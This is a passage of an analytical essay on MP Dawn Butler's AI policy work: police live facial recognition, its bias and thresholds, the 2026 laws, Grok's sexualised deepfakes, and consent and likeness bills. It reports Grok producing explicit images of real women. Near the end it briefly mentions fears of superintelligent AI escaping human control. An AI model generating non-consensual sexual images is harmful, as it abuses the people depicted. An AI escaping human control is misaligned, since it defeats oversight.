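Butler also asked how the Met chose its locations. Chiswick said the Met had never used the technology at a football match and had used it once, unsuccessfully, at Notting Hill Carnival, the annual celebration of Caribbean culture in west London. Butler said she was surprised, because violence against women rises around football matches. Chiswick called this "a really interesting point" to take forward.

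Another MP, Graham Stringer, asked Mansfield whether he could reassure the committee about bias. Mansfield said that differences in recognition rates were small enough to be due to chance, but that at low thresholds the system started to show a bias against black men and women. He believed the Met did not use thresholds that low.

The claim about proving innocence began in the same hearing. Butler described someone whom the Met had wrongly stopped near Oxford Circus in January 2022. She said the person had shown identification but officers still made them take biometric tests. Chiswick did not have the details, but explained that an alert was only a possible identification and that officers did not have to act on it. Butler objected that this was the case "on paper".

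### The debate of November 2024

MPs first debated live facial recognition on 13 November 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs hold first ever debate on live facial recognition*. The Conservative John Whittingdale had secured the Westminster Hall debate. When he remarked that the number of false positives depended partly on the threshold, Butler intervened to say that a police force could easily lower the threshold. Whittingdale agreed, and said he thought forces were mostly behaving responsibly but that nothing required them to, as Parallel Parliament's *Facial Recognition* (2024) records.

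In her speech, Butler explained why a force might lower the match threshold. An officer getting few matches at 0.6 could lower it to 0.5 to get more, and the force would want to show that its expensive system was worth the money. The laboratory did not test any threshold below 0.56, but the trend in its results supports her concern.

Butler was less reliable on the details of bias. She said the system was bad at identifying black and Asian people and had "a lower identification threshold" for them. But police set one threshold for everybody, and Asian subjects had the highest recognition rate in the laboratory's test. Her criticism is more accurate for false positives, which were more common for black and Asian people at low thresholds. She later suggested that about 0.5% of scans misidentified someone, roughly 30 times the laboratory's figure, though she admitted that she could not remember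 the statistic.

Chris Philp, the shadow home secretary, corrected her but mistook error rates per person passing the camera for rates per person stopped. He said that of every 1,000 people stopped, 999 would be the right person, and that in practice the error rate was about 1 in 6,000. He then compared this with stop and search, where about 70% of searches find nothing, and concluded that facial recognition was 4,500 times less likely to lead to an improper stop.

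Later Met figures allow a fairer comparison. Met deployments led to 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025, according to the force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London* reported ten false alerts in the same period, after which officers spoke to six people. So fewer than one stop in a hundred seems to have been a mistake. Philp was right that this is much better than stop and search, but by a factor closer to a hundred than to several thousand.

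Diana Johnson, the policing minister, replied for the Labour government that data protection, equality and human rights law all applied, along with common law and police guidance. But she said no single law gave police the power to use the technology. She said she had assurances that a person would always decide whether to apprehend someone. Parallel Parliament also records that she promised meetings with regulators and civil society groups by the end of the year.

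### Where the burden of proof changes

Butler told the debate that live facial recognition had changed "one of the cornerstones of our democracy" because people the machine identified as guilty had to prove their innocence. She had earlier called this a breach of the principle of "innocent until proven guilty" in The House. Philp answered that a match only gave police a reason to check someone's identity.

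That principle mainly concerns criminal trials, where the prosecution has to prove its case. Philp was right about trials, because an alert shows only that two faces look alike, and a court would need other evidence that the defendant had committed a crime. None of the cases Butler raised ended in a conviction.

An alert alone also doesn't require anyone to prove anything. Officers can look at the pictures and ignore the alert, as they seem to have done with four of the ten false alerts in the Met's 2024–25 figures.

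Her claim is strongest when applied to the police stop. On 23 February 2024 the system flagged Shaun Thompson, a black community worker who volunteers with young people affected by violence, near London Bridge station. Officers doubted that he was the man on the watchlist, but according to Holgate and Farbey they questioned him and made him prove his identity, then threatened him with arrest when he refused to give fingerprints. Whittingdale told MPs that the police had held Thompson for 30 minutes.

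Thompson had to prove his identity rather than his innocence, but the difference is small for someone the police have mistaken for a suspect. He could clear himself only by producing documents. Philp's answer that police can already stop people they suspect does not deal with the fact that these officers continued even though they doubted the system and had reason to. The Conservative David Davis, who sided with Butler, pointed out that stopping people and asking for identity cards is not normal in Britain.

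Whittingdale had mentioned Thompson's case while discussing racial bias, but it is weak evidence of such bias. The man on the watchlist was Thompson's brother, who was on bail on suspicion of seriously injuring him. Brothers often look alike, so the same mistake might have happened with brothers of any race.

An arrest places a heavier burden on the person concerned, who is detained while the police make checks. Officers still legally need reasonable grounds for suspicion, so the burden of proof has not formally shifted, but in practice a false match can supply those grounds. The Met reported no arrests from false live alerts in 2024–25, though there have been allegations of arrests based on false matches from retrospective searches.

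Thompson received a settlement from the Met over his stop. He and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, then challenged the force's revised policy and lost in April 2026. The judges, Holgate and Farbey, decided that its rules on where officers could use the technology and whom they could look for were clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. The claimants had not argued that scanning crowds was disproportionate. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) argues that this narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered, including how much a wrongly flagged person should have to do before officers let them go.

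### Evidence of bias since 2023

The Met's later figures for live facial recognition are far better than the laboratory's, with ten false alerts from more than three million faces, a rate of 0.0003%. Much of the difference is probably due to the higher threshold, which the force sets to at least 0.6 and typically 0.64, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*.

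Eight of the ten false alerts involved black people. The Met said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. By a standard test, though, eight out of ten is hard to attribute to chance unless close to half the people walking past were black. That may be true in some parts of London. Who was on the watchlists could also explain the imbalance, and Butler had asked Chiswick about that in 2023.

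Worse findings came in December 2025, about retrospective searches of the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) had tested the software used for these searches, which was made by a different company, Cognitec. At a lower setting, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white subjects, 4% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for black subjects, according to a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. Black subjects were therefore more than 130 times as likely as white subjects to be falsely matched. The rate was particularly high for black women.

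These results do not contradict the 2023 tests. Mansfield had told the committee that NEC's software was perfect at retrospective searches, but he had measured whether it found people who were in the database. An innocent person is at risk when the real suspect is not in the database and the software returns someone else.

The data protection regulator, the ICO, had learned of the bias only the week before. Its deputy commissioner called this "disappointing" in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The following week, Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reported that the problem had been known for over a year. Forces had successfully lobbied against a measure to address it, complaining that the more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. Butler had described a very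 similar motive to MPs a year earlier, although she was talking about live cameras.

The Home Office said it had bought a replacement with no statistically significant bias, but this did not satisfy Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers. On 19 March 2026 its chair, Lord Alton, wrote to the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, asking whether police were still using the old software and whether the rules would confine them to the settings at which the new software was unbiased (*Facial Recognition Technology*, 2026). He had heard allegations that false matches had led to wrongful arrests of men from ethnic minorities, and he asked how many there had been. He suggested that wider use of live facial recognition might wait for a new law.

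### The new laws of November 2026

The government went ahead and paid to triple the number of live facial recognition vans. Police used the technology at that summer's Notting Hill Carnival to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them. On 4 November 2026, the government announced new laws in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The replacement software for retrospective searches would be available to forces from 2027.

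The plans cover some of what Butler had raised:

| Butler's request or concern | Home Office plan |
|---|---|
| Regulation of police use | A specific law and a binding code of practice |
| Considering approval by a judge beforehand, as in the EU | An independent watchdog, which could seek a court injunction against a force that broke the rules |
| Forces lowering the threshold | Independent tests for bias; no stated minimum threshold |
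| Who is on watchlists, and their demographic make-up | Use only where officers believe wanted people could be present; no demographic breakdown |
| Shops wrongly treating people as thieves | A separate legal code for businesses |
| Wrongly identified people having to prove themselves | No specific protection |

Butler would get the regulation she wanted, but its biggest difference from the EU rules she described is the role of judges. Under the EU rules, police need permission before they start using facial recognition. The British watchdog would act after a force had failed to comply, and the Home Office expects it to go to court only in extreme cases.

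The plan also leaves a gap on thresholds, because independent testing can show that software is fair at 0.64 but does not stop a force from using 0.56. The code of practice could stop this, but the government has yet to write it with the new regulator. The rule about where police may use the cameras seems much like the Met's existing practice, as Chiswick described it in 2023.

The Home Office attributed the changes to a public consultation held from December 2025 to February 2026, and did not mention Butler. She was one of many people asking for a law. Whittingdale had wanted one in 2024, as had the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body on data and AI. Even Philp saw some merit in clearer national rules.

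## Consent, likeness and digital rights

Until 2026, Butler's arguments about AI mostly concerned systems that judge people, such as those used to select job candidates or identify people in a crowd. That January, she turned to AI copies of people's likenesses, after users of X, Elon Musk's social media platform, found that its AI tool, Grok, would turn an ordinary photograph of a woman into a sexually explicit image.

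In *As AI develops at an eye-watering pace and abuse increases*, an article for the left-wing site Left Foot Forward, Butler cited research by The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that Grok had created 4.4 million images in nine days. At least 41% of the posts contained sexualised images of women, which would be about 1.8 million. Butler had received racist AI-generated images of herself on X, and she wrote that black women are often the first targets of such abuse.

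### The digital bill of rights

Butler's answer was a "digital bill of rights", a phrase she had used in the Commons in 2023. In 2024, she said in The House magazine that she hoped MPs would look into a human rights bill on AI's potential harms.

The 2026 version was more specific about what the law should protect, namely a person's image, voice and identity. The law would be based on dignity, bodily autonomy and consent, and would place duties on users, platforms and AI developers. Butler wanted it to centre on the person because rules written for one app or model would be out of date almost as soon as they were written.

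This bill of rights would mainly limit companies and other users, whereas bills of rights usually limit the state. Butler did not say who would enforce it. She wanted to revisit the idea of making every user verify their profile. Verification would help victims find out who had made an image, but it would take anonymity away from people with good reasons for it, such as whistleblowers.

Butler welcomed the government's plan to jail people for up to six months for creating sexually explicit deepfakes. She also wanted education, because she thought mostly men and boys were making them.

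### The Artificial Intelligence (Consent and Misuse) Bill

Ten months later, in *It's Time the Law Caught Up With AI*, published by Left Foot Forward on 10 November, Butler (2026) promoted a bill she had "recently introduced". The article lists four parts of the bill but does not define their terms. The bill's chances are poor. An MP can introduce a private member's bill with only a title and a summary, but Parallel Parliament explains that such bills are unlikely to go further without a high place in the queue for a second reading debate.

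The first part would require a person's consent before anyone uses AI to generate their likeness, such as their face or voice. Butler's rule would extend the law, which mostly covers fakes that are sexual, damaging or misleading, to any copy made without permission, even if it did no harm.

The second part would let people sue when someone breaks the consent rule. This is useful against a company that has used an actor's voice in an advert, but much less so against an anonymous account, because the victim has to find the person responsible and pay for a lawyer.

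The bill would also create criminal offences of making or spreading unauthorised likenesses. Police and prosecutors would then enforce the consent rule, but the offences need limits. If they covered every breach, a teenager who made a harmless video of a friend dancing would be a criminal. Requiring proof of intent or harm would avoid this.

The last part would make AI providers address misuse by users whose prompts break the rules. Butler does not want responsibility to fall only on the person whose identity was exploited. These duties could make the most difference, because one company can block a type of request for millions of users at once.

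An AI provider can't easily tell whether the person in a photograph has consented to an edit. If a user uploads a photograph of someone and asks for a picture of them on a beach, that person might be the user, a friend who agreed or a stranger. The provider could refuse all sexualised edits of real people, which would have prevented much of the Grok abuse. It could also ask for proof of identity, but it would then collect more personal data. Neither method works on models that people download and run on their own computers.

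The NO FAKES Act, a US bill, is an example of how strict these duties could become. It would create the first federal right over AI copies of a person's voice and likeness, and make platforms liable for up to $750,000 per work. According to Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026), platforms would have to both monitor content for such copies and remove them on request. Butler mentions no penalties in her article.

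Butler also wants people to get an alert when someone has used AI to create or alter content involving them. To send one, a platform would usually have to match the faces in the content against a database. That would be facial recognition on a far larger scale than the Met's vans carry out, and Butler has spent years asking for limits on the technology. The platform could offer alerts only to people who sign up, which would at least fit her rule on consent.

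The bill also departs from her advice in January that laws should not target particular technologies. It covers likenesses made with AI, so it would seem not to apply to someone who faked the same picture by hand.

Butler argued only briefly against relying on voluntary principles. She wrote that they "leave fundamental gaps in protection" and that other industries have tried and failed to regulate themselves, but she did not name any. Her earlier account of Grok is better evidence. X took more than a week to agree to stop Grok making the images, and at first suggested that paying subscribers would keep the feature. Users were still reporting sexualised images after the company said it had dealt with the problem. X is only one company, but by Butler's figure it has 600 million users.

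She ended by asking readers to sign a declaration for responsible AI on her website.

### Satire, news, crowds, lookalikes and the dead

Butler sums up her principle as "my likeness, my consent". Few people would object to applying it to faked intimate images. It is harder to apply in other cases, and her summary of the bill leaves most of them unresolved.

If a comedian used AI to make a video of the prime minister singing about tax rises, the prime minister would probably never consent. Taken literally, the rule would ban the video without that consent, although an impressionist could perform the same song on stage. Butler objects to "a convincing digital version of you", so a court might allow an obvious joke, but plenty of good satire is convincing for the first few seconds. Copyright law already has an exception for parody, and this bill would need one too.

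Ordinary news filming appears to fall outside the bill, because a camera records a likeness rather than generating one. But a broadcaster that shows part of a deepfake to warn viewers about it is spreading an unauthorised likeness, which the bill would make an offence.

If a film studio generates 10,000 faces for a football stadium crowd, some will probably look like real people who did not consent, even though nobody set out to copy them. That would break a rule against resemblance but not one against deliberate copying, and Butler has not said which she means. The status of a real photograph is also unclear if a phone has used AI to sharpen the faces in the background, since the software may have partly invented them.

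When an advertiser uses a lookalike, the person who consented may not be the one whose consent was needed. For example, an advertiser could pay an actor who resembles a film star, scan the actor's face and use it to sell perfume. The actor has as much right to license their own face as the star does. The best test is probably whether the advertiser meant viewers to think of the star, though this tests for deception more than consent.

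Butler's article does not mention the dead, who cannot consent to AI likenesses. Parliament could ban such likenesses, let families decide, or leave the dead unprotected. A ban would stop a documentary from recreating Churchill's voice, but without any protection, a stranger could make AI videos of someone's recently dead parent.

### How much the law already covers

The government says existing law deals with much of the harm. In June 2026 an MP asked for an AI bill to help tackle gender-based violence. Kanishka Narayan, the minister, answered that the Online Safety Act "establishes a strong regime", according to Hansard. The Act requires the online services it covers, including some AI services, to tackle illegal content and protect children.

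Ministers had accepted in January that the law needed adding to. They were bringing into force an offence of creating intimate images without consent, and promised to make it illegal for companies to supply "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into nudes. Hansard also shows that they were still exploring how AI chatbots fit under the Act.

In November, Butler asked what protection people have if someone can reproduce their face and voice, and answered, "Right now, not much." This is too pessimistic for one of her three examples, the faked intimate image, because the criminal law now covers it. In another example, a fake recording of someone making offensive remarks, the victim may be able to sue for defamation if the recording seriously harms their reputation and they can afford the case.

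Her remaining example, a fake product endorsement, shows the gap best. A celebrity can sue for "passing off", a claim against people who trade on someone else's commercial reputation, but a teacher or bus driver usually has no such reputation, so the claim is not much use to them.

The Online Safety Act does not close that gap. Its duties on illegal content depend on other laws to define what is illegal, so if copying a person's voice is not a crime, a platform may be able to leave the recording up. This is a good argument for the criminal offences Butler proposes, because platforms would probably have to deal with more of these copies.

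Butler's general complaint has support in Parliament. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called the law on AI "patchy and confused" in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* and warned that some victims would be unable to get redress. The committee also criticised large developers' freedom to pass liability on to the organisations using their systems. It wanted whoever is best able to prevent the harm to be responsible for it, which is close to Butler's reasoning on providers.

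### Digital twins and personality rights

Chi Onwurah, who had beaten Butler in the contest to chair the science committee, proposed a related law that September. UK Parliament's *Personal Data (Digital Twins) Bill* (2026) lists it as a ten minute rule bill, a type of private member's bill that a backbencher introduces with a short speech.

In *Personal Data (Digital Twin)*, a briefing on the bill, Onwurah is mainly concerned with the models that technology companies build of their users. A company can combine data on someone's friends, likes, purchases and viewing habits to predict their behaviour and target adverts at them. Onwurah is especially worried about children, whose data companies may collect from cameras in cots and "smart" toys. These models need not include a face or a voice, so Butler's bill might not cover them.

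Onwurah is more precise about consent. She would use the definition in UK data protection law, which requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Children under 13 could not give it. She also suggests exemptions for educational research and for people who have died, which would settle a question Butler leaves open.

Onwurah says her definition will cover deepfakes, but it probably will not cover still pictures. In the provisional wording, a digital twin simulates a person's appearance or thinking and also has characteristics such as speech, knowledge or personality. A photograph that Grok has altered has none of these. The bill's long title does not support her claim either, since it refers to software that models a person's "preferences or behaviours". Parliament could pass both bills without much duplication.

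Other countries offer different models. Onwurah points to France, which treats control over one's image as part of the right to privacy. In PoliticsHome, an MP who had been the victim of a deepfake cited Denmark, which has proposed protecting people's likenesses through copyright law. A right based on privacy mainly helps people refuse use of their likeness, while one modelled on copyright is easier to license for money.

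Equity, the performers' union, wants the UK to create "personality rights" over a person's likeness and voice. Equity (2026) put the demand to Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, after she pledged to tackle abusive and non-consensual images. The union complains in its petition, *Protect Performers* (Megaphone UK), that technology companies have taken creative workers' material and personal data without proper consent, transparency or payment.

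Butler's summary of her bill does not mention payment. A simple consent rule could also leave performers unprotected if they had to sign away their likeness to get a job. Onwurah's requirement that consent be freely given would make such a contract easier to challenge.

The law firm Mills & Reeve runs the My Name, My Face campaign, which calls for personality rights for everyone. Business Quarter's *Deepfake campaign demands stronger identity rights* (2026) describes the campaign's aim as a clearer legal basis for challenging digital impersonation, including fabricated videos and voice recordings. This aim is closest to the part of Butler's bill that would let people sue. Law firms would gain work from a new right to sue, but the campaign may still be right about the gap in the law.

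Butler named Equity and My Name, My Face among the organisations she was proud to work alongside. She also named ControlAI and the think tank Demos.

### The most powerful AI

ControlAI, a non-profit organisation with a different main concern, warns of an "extinction risk" from superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people. It drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced as a private member's bill. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill aims to prevent the development of such systems in the UK and beyond. In *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Perrigo (2026) linked the bill and a similar American effort to growing fears that AI will escape human control.

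That September more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham, by then prime minister, to back Sobel's bill. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

Neither of Butler's 2026 articles on AI mentions Sobel's bill or superintelligence. Her praise for ControlAI is weak evidence that she wants a ban, because she was promoting a bill on likenesses and listed ControlAI beside a performers' union and a campaign about deepfakes. She came closest to the subject in a January aside, when she wrote that AI tools do not act independently, "well yet at least".

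Butler also chaired a Westminster Hall debate on AI safety on 10 December 2025, which the independent MP Iqbal Mohamed opened (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Chairs have to be impartial, so this is not evidence of her opinion either.

Butler's own bill would do little about the danger that worries ControlAI, which is that people might be unable to control AI systems. Sobel's bill is about that danger, whereas the duties Butler's bill places on providers concern people who give an AI system harmful commands.
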